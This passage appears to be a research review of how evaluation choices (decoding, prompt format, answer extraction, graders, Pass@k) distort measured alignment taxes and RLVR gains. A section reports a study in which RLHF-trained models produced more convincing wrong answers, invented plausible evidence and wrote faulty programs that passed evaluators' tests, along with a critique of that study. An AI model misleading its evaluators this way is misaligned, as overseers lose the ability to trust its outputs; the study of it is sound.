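The more serious problem is that the two kinds of model were also treated differently in other ways. Munjal and colleagues used Wang and Zhou's chain-of-thought decoding for the base models. Ordinary greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step. Chain-of-thought decoding takes the k most probable first tokens and greedily continues each into a separate answer. Many base models tend to give a number immediately, and a different first token can lead them to work through the problem instead. With k = 20, the method produces 20 answers, each with a different first token.

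The aligned models' 20 samples were ordinary ones, drawn at a temperature of 0.05. Sampling at temperature T makes each token's chance proportional to p^(1/T), where p is its original probability. At T = 0.05 the exponent is 20, so a token half as probable as the most likely one is chosen about a millionth as often. The aligned models must often have given nearly the same answer 20 times, while the base models had 20 different starts, which gave the base models a large advantage under Pass@20.

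Wang and Zhou tried their method on both versions of Mistral-7B, which makes it possible to work out what one-sided use does. These are the aligned model's leads, in percentage points:

| Test | Greedy for both | New method for base only | New method for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +21.3 | +6.1 | +13.1 |
| MultiArith (arithmetic problems) | +23.5 | −7.9 | +20.8 |
| Year parity (was someone born in an even year?) | +27.2 | −3.8 | +7.5 |

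On two of the three tests, giving the better method only to the base model reverses the sign of the measured effect. Wang and Zhou also had the method select one answer from ten paths, whereas Munjal and colleagues gave credit if any of the 20 paths was correct. Decoding could easily explain Llama3-70B's four-point deficit with eight examples.

Munjal and colleagues wanted to know whether base models with stronger sampling could match aligned ones, and their results are relevant to that question. The comparison might help a developer decide whether to pay for instruction tuning, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the tuning, because the sampling also differs. The researchers acknowledge that they left a comparison with identical sampling for future work.

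The aligned Llama3-70B gained 33 points when it was given eight examples, apparently with the same sampling settings, so decoding can't explain everything and the prompt must have mattered too. The output format may be one reason. Munjal and colleagues asked the aligned models, but not the base models, to reply in JSON, a structured data format, with one field for the reasoning and another for the answer.

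Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that the aligned Llama-3-8B scored 75.1% on GSM8K in free text, 64.7% when asked for JSON, and 48.9% when the prompt also specified the fields. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found smaller losses on MATH-500, a harder test. Asking for JSON alone lowered the aligned Qwen3-8B's score by 9.1 points and SmolLM3-3B's by 11.9. The penalty varies widely across models. Some newer commercial models lost nothing, and *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports changes between −5.7 and +3.4 points for three models. Lee and colleagues also found that adding worked examples recovered little of the loss, whereas eight examples removed nearly all of the deficit in Munjal and colleagues' study, so the JSON request may account for part of that deficit but probably not most of it.

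Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They also found that aligned models scored lower on GSM8K when the prompt had no examples, but they traced this to the answer extractor. The prompt told the models to put the answer in a box, but common evaluation software took the last number in the output, which could come from text after the box. When they read the number from the box instead, the models did better without examples than with them. The examples had mainly shown the models where to put the answer. Under the faulty extractor, the examples still helped when the researchers replaced their questions and reasoning with "xxx" but kept the phrase "So the answer is".

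Munjal and colleagues used different software, which repaired malformed JSON, so they can't have had precisely this fault. But an outside comparison also suggests that their scores without examples are too low. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), three aligned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 77% to 85% on GSM8K with a single attempt and no formatting instructions. In Munjal and colleagues' test, the five largest aligned models, including one with a trillion parameters, scored 58% to 70% with 20 attempts. A reader of the raw outputs could tell whether the missing answers were wrong, absent or in the wrong place. (On Math-500, the choice between two graders even reverses the sign for Kimi-K2.)

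### Lost or merely not elicited

If a different prompt restores a model's score, the model hadn't lost the ability. The aligned Llama3-70B solved 91.5% of GSM8K problems with eight examples in the prompt, so alignment training can't have destroyed its ability to solve a third of them. Only the remaining four points could be a real loss. But when no prompt restores a score, the ability may be gone, or the researchers may not have found the right prompt.

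A prompt can also teach a model a method it didn't have. Wang and Zhou argue that, on simple mathematics, prompts mostly bring out reasoning the model already has, while on complicated artificial tasks, the worked examples give it a procedure to imitate. After correcting the extractor, Cheng and colleagues found that examples did not improve reasoning in recent strong models but did help older or weaker ones, such as Llama2-7B.

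The same question arises for factual knowledge. Many researchers believe that reinforcement learning improves reasoning at the expense of memorized facts. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, compared eight pairs of released models, each pair made up of an "instruct" version and a "reasoning" version that writes long chains of thought. (Parametric knowledge is what a model stores in its weights.) One benchmark, MedConceptsQA, tests knowledge of what medical codes mean. For instance, code 57.95 in one system stands for replacing a urinary catheter.

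DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 77.8% when asked for a direct answer, and its instruct counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, scored 54.1%. The researchers then used a structured prompt, asking the models to recall the hierarchy of codes step by step, from chapter to range to individual code, before answering. R1's score rose to 79.2% and V3's to 71.7%, narrowing the gap from 23.7 points to 7.5. Across all eight pairs, the reasoning models' average lead fell from 16.4 points to 2.1, and the instruct model scored higher in three pairs.

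The prompt told the models how to search but didn't supply the codes, so the instruct models evidently had much of the knowledge already. But two of the three reversals are only about one point and could be due to chance. The third, a 5.1-point lead for the instruct version of Qwen3-235B, arose partly because the structured prompt lowered the reasoning model's score from 64.1% to 58.0%.

These pairs compare two kinds of aligned model, so they can't show what alignment training did to a base model. For Qwen2.5-32B, Zhang and colleagues tested the base model too. It scored 22.1% with the direct prompt, no better than guessing among four options, and 40.4% with the structured one. The instruct model scored 37.9% and 46.9%. Neither prompt shows an alignment tax, but the instruct model's lead was 15.8 points with the direct prompt and only 6.5 with the structured one. Much of its lead with the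 direct prompt came from easier access to knowledge the base model already had.

Because released models differ in many ways, Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-8B-Instruct. They trained it on 731 obscure facts that it couldn't recall, then tested it on 208 facts that are common in a large pretraining corpus but that it had failed to recall in three tries. The two sets involved different kinds of relation. The model answered 10.1% of the test questions correctly after reinforcement learning, and about 1% after supervised fine-tuning on the same training facts. A model that fails three times may succeed on the fourth by luck, but luck should have helped both versions. The better explanation is that reinforcement learning improved the model's search of its memory. It recovered only about 21 of the 208 facts, though, so most of the failures remain unexplained.

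### Three notions of a fair prompt

Researchers disagree about which prompt makes the comparison between a base model and an aligned one fair. Some give both models the same text. *LLM DNA* (2025), which uses models' outputs to infer how they are related, defends this approach for comparisons between chat models and base models, and found that leaving out the chat template improved its predictions by 1% to 3%. Using the same text measures how a model's response to a fixed input changes, so any difference beyond sampling noise comes from the weights.

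Even when both models receive identical text, the choice of text can change the measured effect of alignment. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produces gibberish when the prompt contains chat-template tokens. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of prompt format on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, another base model. Averaged over five mathematics tests, the model scored 38.2% with the bare question, 26.5% with Qwen's chat template, 23.8% with four worked examples, and 0.0% with a template used to train a DeepSeek model. If an aligned model scored 30% with every one of these prompts, alignment would appear to add 30 points under the DeepSeek template and remove about 8 with the bare question.

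Others give each model its native format. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026), aligned models receive a direct question inside their chat template, and base models receive a statement to complete. This serves a different target quantity, the difference between two models when people use each as intended. It suits someone choosing which model to deploy, but it combines two effects:

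M(aligned, chat) − M(base, plain) = [M(aligned, plain) − M(base, plain)] + [M(aligned, chat) − M(aligned, plain)].

Comparing base and aligned models on the same text leaves out what the native format adds for the aligned model. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) measured that effect. Its main experiment gave base and aligned models the same passages to test whether they can track a character's mistaken belief about where an object is. Because this might be unfair to the aligned models, the researchers retested 21 of them with chat templates and direct questions. Average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, but the best single score still came from the plain passages. A gain of that size could reverse a close comparison, but not a 30-point difference.

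*As a Language Model* (2026) recommends testing the aligned model with and without its template to separate the effects of weights and format. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira and colleagues test every combination of model and format. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) compared base and aligned Qwen2.5 models on how well their preferences between answers matched a reference ranking. Adding the chat template changed the size of some differences, but the aligned model matched the ranking better at every model size with either format.

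The third rule is to find the best prompt for each model. This measures what each model can do when someone tries hard to elicit the capability, so this comparison is needed to support a claim that alignment training destroyed it. The last column of the GSM8K table approximates this comparison with only two prompts. The base model scores higher in seven of the eight pairs, but never by more than 3.9 points, and the unequal decoding still favors it.

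A model's native format is not always the best one. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found that chat templates lowered accuracy on all six models in a test with 200 mathematics questions. Researchers therefore have to try different prompts, but trying more of them on one model than on another biases the comparison. If ten prompts are equally good and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, the highest of the ten scores will on average be about 1.5 points too high. A model tested with ten prompts and given its highest score would therefore seem to beat an equally able model tested with one.

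The remedy is to try the same number of prompts on both models and choose among the prompts using questions outside the test. When Liu and colleagues compared several base models, they selected templates by attempted answers rather than accuracy. They had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response tried to answer the question, correctly or not, and gave each model the template that produced the most attempts.

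## How answers are read and graded

A grading program turns a model's response into a score in three steps. It extracts what looks like the final answer, normalizes it by removing differences that shouldn't matter, such as a dollar sign or the comma in 1,000, and compares the result with the answer key. Any of these steps can cause two models that answer equally well to get different scores.

Normalization never covers every way of writing an answer. Munjal and colleagues checked some outputs by hand and found that one grader rejected a correct answer of one quarter because the model had used the LaTeX typesetting command for large fractions and the answer key used the ordinary one. Two graders rejected the answer "C" because the key had the letter in brackets. If alignment training makes a model use one of these forms more often, its score changes even though its mathematical ability doesn't.

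Extractors also differ in what they do when they find no answer. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) tested nine extractors from six public code repositories and found five different behaviors. For example, some return nothing, while one returns the model's entire response. Lyu's scoring compares the first character of the extractor's output with the answer key, so a returned response that begins with "Answer" counts as choosing option A.

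Refusals are missing answers too, and how they are scored can turn a measured loss into a gain. Suppose a base model attempts all 100 questions on a chemistry test and gets 66 right, while the aligned model refuses ten as dangerous and gets 63 of the other 90 right. If refusals count as wrong, the aligned model scores three points lower than the base model (63% against 66%). If they are left out, it scores four points higher (70% against 66%). The first method measures how often a user gets a right answer. The second is closer to a measure of what the model knows, but it favors the aligned model if the ten refused questions were hard. Scoring both models on the same 90 questions would remove that advantage.

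A multiple-choice test can avoid extraction by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the options. This measures something slightly different, since a model may write an answer other than the one it initially rates most probable. The method also seems to be rare in this area. Lyu looked at 18 recent releases of reasoning models, which reported 17 sets of multiple-choice results outside the models' training domain. Thirteen sets came from generated text and one came from probabilities. The developers didn't say which method they used for the other three.

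### Gains that come from the answer box

In the main experiment, Lyu scored the same stored outputs with several extractors to isolate the extractor's effect. The outputs came from pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and a model that its developers had trained from it with RLVR alone, without instruction or preference tuning. The models answered multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks outside mathematics: MMLU and its harder version MMLU-Pro, which cover many academic subjects, and ARC-Challenge, which covers school science.

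One ARC-Challenge question asks for a runner's average speed. Qwen2.5-7B, the base model, says in its last sentence that option B, 5 m/s, is correct. The model trained from it with RLVR ends its response with B inside `\boxed{}`, a LaTeX command that draws a box around an answer. Both models are right, but an extractor that reads only the box gives credit only to the RLVR model.

To measure how much this matters, Lyu wrote a fixed extractor, ω, which accepts a clearly stated answer in the box or in the text. If h is an extractor from public code, the two gains are

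g_rep = acc(RL, h) − acc(base, h),

g_fix = acc(RL, ω) − acc(base, ω),

where acc is the accuracy that an extractor gives a model. The format gain is g_rep − g_fix, and the format share is the format gain divided by g_rep. On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the box-only extractor reported a gain of 30.6 points and the fixed one 9.8. The format gain was therefore 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain.

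Lyu pooled 46 comparisons from four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. Each comparison tested one pair on one benchmark with one prompt and one public extractor. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the fixed extractor, so 82% of the original gain was format gain (95% confidence interval 77% to 87%). Among outputs in which the fixed extractor found an answer, 29.5% of those from the base models contained a box, compared with 66.9% of those from the RLVR models. On two mathematics benchmarks where both the base and RLVR models almost always used the box, extractors that read only the box showed almost no format gain.

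Lyu wrote the extractor that produced this result. As a check, two language models read 2,720 of the responses without seeing the answer key or knowing which model had written them. A third settled their disagreements, but no person has checked the readings, which gave a format share of 77%. Where the fixed extractor had found an answer, the readers found the same one 98.6% of the time. Their figure is lower than the extractor's because, where the extractor had found no answer, they recovered more correct answers from the RLVR models than from the base models.

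The readers also cast doubt on the remaining 9.8 points in the ARC-Challenge case. On a sample of 80 of those questions, they found both models 90% accurate. The base model had often written out its chosen option on a separate line, which the fixed extractor didn't cover. With an extractor from Qwen's own evaluation code, which picks up letters in the text, the gain was only 1.0 point.

The 82% figure is specific to the models, prompts and extractors tested. Lyu pooled only comparisons with a clearly positive reported gain, which favors cases where the public extractor made the RLVR model look better than it was. Including every comparison with a nonzero gain lowers the share to 75%. Nearly all of the gain comes from extractors that look in the box first, and Lyu, not the extractors' developers, applied most of them to these benchmarks. For one pair on MMLU, the format share was 88% and 86%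 with the study's two prompts but 31% with a third prompt from a pilot.

The effect almost disappears in a larger pair of models. Lyu compared Qwen2.5-32B with a successor trained by another recipe, DAPO, and found a format share of 2.1% (confidence interval −18.5% to 19.9%). The base model used the box in 99% of its outputs when the prompt asked for it, and the DAPO model seldom used it without being asked, so training had moved few answers into the box. This pair differs from the smaller ones in size, recipe and developer, and one pair isn't enough to tell which of these matters.

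### The dispute over under-measured base models

A year earlier, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) had raised a similar suspicion in the essay *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*. They examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. In most, the starting model's reported score was well below the score in its official release or in standardized evaluations. In quite a few cases, even the trained model scored below the properly measured starting model. Chandak and colleagues listed possible causes, including answer formats, parsing, sampling temperature and limits on output length.

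In *Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven papers, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards, and its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. But the paper reported a score of 49.4% before training, while a standardized evaluation had found 64.3%. A short review by Graphcore Research, also titled *Spurious Rewards*, subtracted this 15-point difference from each gain and estimated that random rewards had raised the score by about 5 points.

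That subtraction compares a trained model under one protocol with a base model under another. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong post pointed out that a better evaluation might raise every model's score by 15 points, so the gains would remain. Chandak and colleagues agreed that all the models should ideally go through one reliable evaluation, but said that, as far as they knew, the trained weights hadn't been released. The commenter concluded that the papers gave insufficient evidence for their claims, which is a weaker criticism than saying the claims are false.

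In Lyu's tests, a better extractor helped one model much more than the other. On MMLU, replacing a box-only extractor with the fixed one raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 24.0% to 53.6%, but raised its RLVR successor's only from 55.8% to 57.4%. An equal 15-point correction for both models is therefore a poor default assumption. These results don't settle the dispute, though, because the successor is a different model from the ones in *Spurious Rewards* and the test is also different.

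In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team acknowledged that baselines vary with the prompt and reported that the paper's results held across several prompts. The team had also found that using LaTeX filler text as the prompt raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. This supports part of the essay's argument. If meaningless text can raise the score almost as much as training with random rewards did, a 20-point gain on this model is weak evidence that training improved its reasoning.

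### Hidden and invented taxes

Lyu's results and the disputed papers concern apparent gains from RLVR, whereas an alignment tax is a loss. But alignment training also changes how a model writes its answers, so the same error can hide a tax, as in the hypothetical example earlier. It can also make a tax appear where there is none, if training moves answers away from where the extractor searches.

One of Lyu's comparisons shows how answer extraction could hide a tax. With a box-only extractor, RLVR appeared to raise Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro by 25.2 points, but scoring the same outputs with the fixed extractor showed a loss of 1.6 points. This loss doesn't prove there was a tax, because it is within sampling error and the fixed extractor found fewer answers in the trained model's outputs than in the base model's. However, the box-only extractor would have hidden a real loss of that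 size.

The opposite happened in a pilot with Llama-3.1-8B and its RLVR successor. The table shows the trained model's accuracy minus the base model's, in percentage points. The Qwen pair was tested on 500 ARC-Challenge questions, and the Llama pair on 100 questions from ARC-Challenge and MMLU.

| Extractor | Where it looks | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH benchmark code | The last box | +30.6 | 0.0 |
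| Open-Reasoner-Zero | The last box, otherwise the whole response | +30.6 | +5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | The box and letters in the text | +1.0 | −16.0 |
| simple-evals | A line reading "Answer: X" | −1.8 | −19.0 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | Stated answers in the box or text | +9.8 | −19.0 |

For the Llama pair, the same outputs show a change of +5.0 or −19.0 depending on how they are graded, and both confidence intervals exclude zero. Neither number measures a change in ability. The gain comes from scoring a whole response by its first character, and the loss comes from missing answers, because the fixed extractor found an answer in 80 of the base model's outputs and only 53 of the trained model's. Among the answers it found, 73.8% of the base model's and 75.5% of the trained model's were right. Those percentages cover different sets of questions, so the 1.7-point lead isn't a fair estimate either,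 but it gives no sign of a 19-point loss of knowledge.

The simple-evals extractor produced even starker errors elsewhere. It searches for a line that the simple-evals prompt requests but Lyu's prompts didn't. In 14 of the 25 multiple-choice comparisons where the fixed extractor could adequately extract both models' answers, simple-evals gave the RLVR model exactly 0%. A score of zero is easy to recognize as a fault, but an extractor that missed a tenth of an aligned model's answers would produce a believable alignment tax.

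### Two graders on Math-500

Munjal and colleagues examined an apparent alignment tax on Math-500 (also spelled MATH-500). They scored the same eight pairs of models, again by Pass@20, with two grading programs, a standard grader and Math-Verify. In five pairs, the aligned model scored higher under both graders. The table shows the other three pairs, with differences in percentage points.

| Model pair | Standard grader: aligned, base | Difference | Math-Verify: aligned, base | Difference |
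|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73.4%, 85.8% | −12.4 | 83.0%, 83.0% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.0%, 88.8% | −10.8 | 84.4%, 85.2% | −0.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 94.2%, 93.8% | +0.4 | 88.6%, 89.0% | −0.4 |

For Qwen3-14B, switching from the standard grader to Math-Verify raised the aligned model's score by a net 32 problems and lowered the base model's by 18. This cut the aligned model's deficit from 54 problems to 4, so the substantial alignment tax measured with the standard grader almost disappeared.

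Kimi-K2's result changes sign, but it is best read as a tie under either grader. On 500 problems, 0.4 points is two problems. Even if the two versions had differed on only two problems, chance alone would give both to the same version half the time. If they differed on more, a net lead of two would be even weaker evidence. Math-Verify also lowered both versions' scores by nearly the same amount, about five points.

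The smaller differences measured with Math-Verify aren't necessarily the true ones. Math-Verify was the grader that rejected the large fraction, and Munjal and colleagues manually checked only some examples. Even with the same grader, the aligned and base models' answers were extracted differently. The aligned models' answers came from the JSON replies described earlier. For the base models, a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, extracted the first final answer it found in each response, without being given the question.

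The grader also affects a second conclusion in the study. Munjal and colleagues took large drops on altered versions of the problems as a sign that aligned models generalize poorly. The aligned Qwen3-14B fell from 78.0% to 39.8% under the standard grader, but only from 84.4% to 68.1% under Math-Verify. Switching to Math-Verify removes more than half of the 38-point drop.

### Human approval and correctness

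Human readers wouldn't reject a large fraction of correct answers, but they can accept a wrong answer that sounds right. Such mistakes raise f, the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, in the earlier equation for a measured score. Preference tuning might raise f directly, since it rewards a model for answers that people approve of.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program. For each task, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate example solutions, used it as the baseline, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. They tried two reward models for the reading task. One was a general model trained on preferences from Chatbot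 Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The other was trained specifically on people's judgments of such arguments. For programming, they imitated a hurried human by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and nobody saw the same question twice. Wen and colleagues counted an output as approved if the evaluator was more than 50% confident that it was correct.

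| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely improved in any setting. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment, gives the change as −1.8 points for the general reward. The last column covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it shows that the wrong answers became more convincing. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance.

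People also supplied the correct answers for the reading task, but they had no time limit. The evaluators, who did have one, saw an improvement that those answers didn't support.

Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The evaluators spent as much time on the later outputs as on the earlier ones, and most evaluators became less accurate. When the researchers rewarded real correctness instead, accuracy rose and the wrong answers misled people far less often. The tuned model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more plausible. Its faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

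In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute that the original study used ordinary RLHF. They found that the training code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, which left too little information to answer about 87% of the questions. The reward model was not given the passage at all. Training under these conditions can make a model's answers sound more correct without making them more accurate.

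A repeat of the reading experiment with the general reward gave both models the full passage, used the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. Another version restored the original limits on access to the passage but kept the other changes. The model then learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the passage therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, while the newer model or the reasoning may explain why accuracy stopped falling.

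*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the forum version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that popular training software commonly truncates long inputs, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate supervisors who have no time to check long documents. Supervisors' lack of time is a real problem, but it doesn't justify truncating the passage for the model that had to answer. The original paper also presented its setup as standard practice and mentioned neither restriction.

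The critique weakens the claim that standard RLHF makes models misleading more than it weakens the finding about human graders. The models from the flawed training still produced wrong answers that people approved more often, and the evaluators did not know which model they were judging. Chandna and colleagues also tested only one of the three settings. In the programming setting, the code cut off about a third of the prompts, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) adds theoretical support for the mechanism by deriving conditions under which bias in human ratings makes a learned reward favor agreement over correctness.

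Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, so their corrected model could have become both more accurate and better at defending its remaining mistakes. Approval would then rise more than accuracy, and a study that used approval to measure capability would overstate the benefit of preference tuning. People's preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 may likewise overstate its gain in capability, and is compatible with the losses OpenAI found when it scored the models against reference answers.

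## How many attempts each model gets

Even with a perfect grader, a study has to decide how many answers to grade. Someone using an assistant usually reads one reply, while a programmer with automatic tests can generate a hundred programs and keep one that passes. Pass@k covers both cases by extending the Pass@20 metric described earlier to any number of attempts, k. A trained model can beat its base model at k = 1 and lose to it at k = 100 on the same problems.

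If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

and the score on a test is the average over its problems. Since p is unknown, researchers draw n answers per problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. The usual estimate for one problem is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

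where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. If three of ten answers are correct, 21 of the 45 possible pairs contain no correct answer, so pass@2 is 24/45, or 53%. Putting p = 0.3 into the first formula gives 51%. That shortcut is too low on average, whereas the estimate from groups is unbiased.

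### Why the curves cross

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and the trained model with probabilities 0.9 and 0.

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Pass@3 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Pass@4 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Pass@10 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

The trained model scores higher than the base model with up to three attempts and lower from the fourth on. Its gain on the first problem is large at k = 1 but almost nothing at k = 10, because the base model then solves that problem 97% of the time. Its loss on the second problem is small at k = 1, where the base model succeeds 10% of the time, but large at k = 10, where the base model succeeds 65% of the time and the trained model still never does. This happens whenever training concentrates a model's answers on a wrong one and eliminates a rarer correct one.

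Both comparisons are accurate, but they measure different quantities. The difference also appears when the alignment tax is measured in computation, as described earlier. The base model needs three attempts to match the trained model's single-attempt score of 0.45, so the tax is negative at that score. It needs five attempts to reach 0.60, a score the trained model can't reach with any number of attempts.

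### Base models overtake RLVR models

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found such crossings in mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, and compared each with a version further trained by RLVR alone. The tests ranged from GSM8K to AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems. The researchers gave both models in a pair the same prompt, without worked examples, and drew 128 or 1,024 answers per problem.

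The RLVR models scored higher with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128. On AIME, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The RLVR model trained from it solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

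They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection, and tested it at several stages. These are its scores in percent on 821 held-out Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500:

| RLVR steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
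| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps, the trained model was still slightly ahead on MATH-500 at k = 256, as were models trained with five other algorithms. The narrowing is therefore less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. Most of the loss came later in training, when pass@1 was barely improving.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two hard tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They attribute this to continued training on problems the model can already solve given enough attempts. A typical run samples eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is right and the true success rate is about 1/8,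 pass@256 is already within a trillionth of 1, so more training on that problem can't raise it. But that training can still make the model's answers less varied and lower pass@256 on other problems.

When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Rewarding correct answers therefore does not necessarily cause the loss seen in ordinary runs.

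These experiments tested RLVR, not training on human preferences. They matter for claims about alignment training because many finished assistants have had both. If an assistant solves fewer problems than its base model in 256 attempts, RLVR may be the reason. RLHF doesn't necessarily have the same effect. In Anthropic's HumanEval comparison, the largest RLHF model beat its code model even with 100 attempts.

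Yue and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had supervised training on long solutions written by a stronger model. It beat its base model at every k they tried, so not all post-training causes the narrowing.

### Lucky guesses and sound reasoning

With enough attempts, a model can get a correct answer without being able to solve the problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) tested the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a set of probability questions with only 30 different answers. Within 8,192 attempts per question, the model had answered every question correctly at least once, a pass@k of 1. Guessing uniformly among the 30 answers would score 97% with 100 attempts. Even on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, uniform guessing with 1,024 attempts would solve 64% of the problems on average.

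Dragoi and colleagues propose reporting Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves on at least a fraction τ of its attempts. They show that pass@k is a weighted average of these shares:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ.

At k = 1, every success-rate threshold τ has equal weight. As k grows, the weight moves toward τ = 0, so pass@k gives more credit for problems the model almost never solves. On a harder version of the probability questions, the starting model did well when a success rate below 1% was enough, but its coverage dropped sharply at a threshold of 2.5%. Averaged over five kinds of problem, the starting model solved 1.1% of problems at least 80% of the time, compared with 12.0% after RLVR with GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same question.

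Guessing can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They found the same crossings in programming, where a lucky guess would have to pass every test. They also removed AIME problems that the 7-billion-parameter base model could occasionally answer without reasoning, and the curves still crossed on the 18 that were left. For the hardest of these, they read the solutions that had led to correct answers. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of six problems, after they excluded an ambiguous case, and the RLVR model for four of six. These numbers are very small, but they show that the base model's rare successes weren't all luck.

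In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced CoT-Pass@K, a metric that counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RLVR model trained from it. The base model caught up with the trained one on ordinary pass@k and sometimes overtook it, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the stricter metric for AIME 2024 and 2025 at every K up to 1,024. RLVR made little difference on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, another competition set, and brought no improvement on Minerva.

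A language model with 8 billion parameters judged the reasoning, because there were too many solutions to read by hand. Wen and colleagues had it check each solution several times, and the AIME result held whether they required one approval, a majority or all of them. Repeated checks reduce random mistakes, but they don't remove any consistent preference for the style of reasoning that RLVR produces. If the judge accepts neat but faulty solutions more readily than untidy ones, it favors the trained model. A large K makes this bias worse, since one wrongly accepted solution is enough to count a problem as solved. The result is good evidence that scoring only final answers exaggerates the range of AIME problems the base model can solve, but it comes from one pair of models.

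### Temperature, top-p and length limits

Pass@k relies on repeated attempts being different, and the sampling settings determine how different they are. Besides temperature, many studies set top-p, which limits the choice at each step to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

Suppose a model starts a problem with a wrong step 96% of the time and the right one 4%, and the right step always leads to the correct answer. With top-p set to 0.95, the model never takes the right step, so pass@k is zero for every k. With top-p set to 1, the same model with the same weights has a pass@100 of 98%.

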